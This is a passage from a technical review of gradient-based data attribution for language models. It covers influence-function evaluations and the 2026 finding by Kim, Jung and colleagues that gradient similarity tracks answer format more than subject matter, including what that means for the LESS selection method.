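K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. This supports using a curvature matrix.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences had a plausible connection to the query. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model choose between "himself" and "herself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant data on average, but that this data often lacks the target property.

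The test is stricter than a leave-one-out test in one respect, because it counts a sentence without the property as a miss even if removing that sentence would lower the model's score on the query. It also judges individual scores by the effect of removing a group. When thousands of sentences contain the same construction, each may have a leave-one-out effect close to zero, like the ten copies above, so even exact scores might not rank them first. The results are also uncertain because the experiment used one random seed per model and scored a sample of about five million sentences.

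### Answer format and subject matter

A high gradient similarity might reflect what two examples are about, or only the form of their answers. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They took questions from five benchmarks covering trivia, reading, mathematics, science and code, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats. The formats fall into three classes: yes-or-no judgments, a choice among four labelled options, and structured output in JSON. This gave 35 datasets, and they used 64 examples from each.

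For every pair of datasets A and B, the average cosine was computed between gradients from A and gradients from B. Noise in individual gradients lowers this average, so it was divided by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines between the gradients of different questions within each dataset. For example, if the raw cosine is 0.08, c_A is 0.25 and c_B is 0.16, the corrected value is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

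Pairs of datasets with the same format but different subjects had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Pairs with the same questions but formats from different classes had a cosine of about zero, no higher than pairs that shared neither. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining checkpoints to final instruction-tuned models.

Kim and colleagues also examined data selected by LESS, a method that chooses fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target benchmark. The selected data contained disproportionately many examples in the target's format. For a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with a letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For a benchmark with worked reasoning, examples with reasoning steps were 2.4 times as common. Xia and colleagues, who developed LESS, had argued that it goes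 beyond surface form to find examples of the necessary reasoning skills.

This is strong evidence against treating plain gradient similarity as a sign of shared subject matter, but it does not show that the scores predict retraining badly. Training on multiple-choice questions may make a model better at answering with a letter, in which case a high score is correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that matching the format often improves benchmark results, and say they dispute the interpretation of LESS, not its measured gains.

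Their main measurement also leaves out the inverse curvature matrix. If many training examples share an answer format, the format probably lies along directions of high curvature, which the inverse reduces the most. Methods such as EK-FAC and LoRIF might therefore depend less on format. To test this, one could repeat the comparison with these methods' scores and retrain without the examples that share only the format or only the subject.
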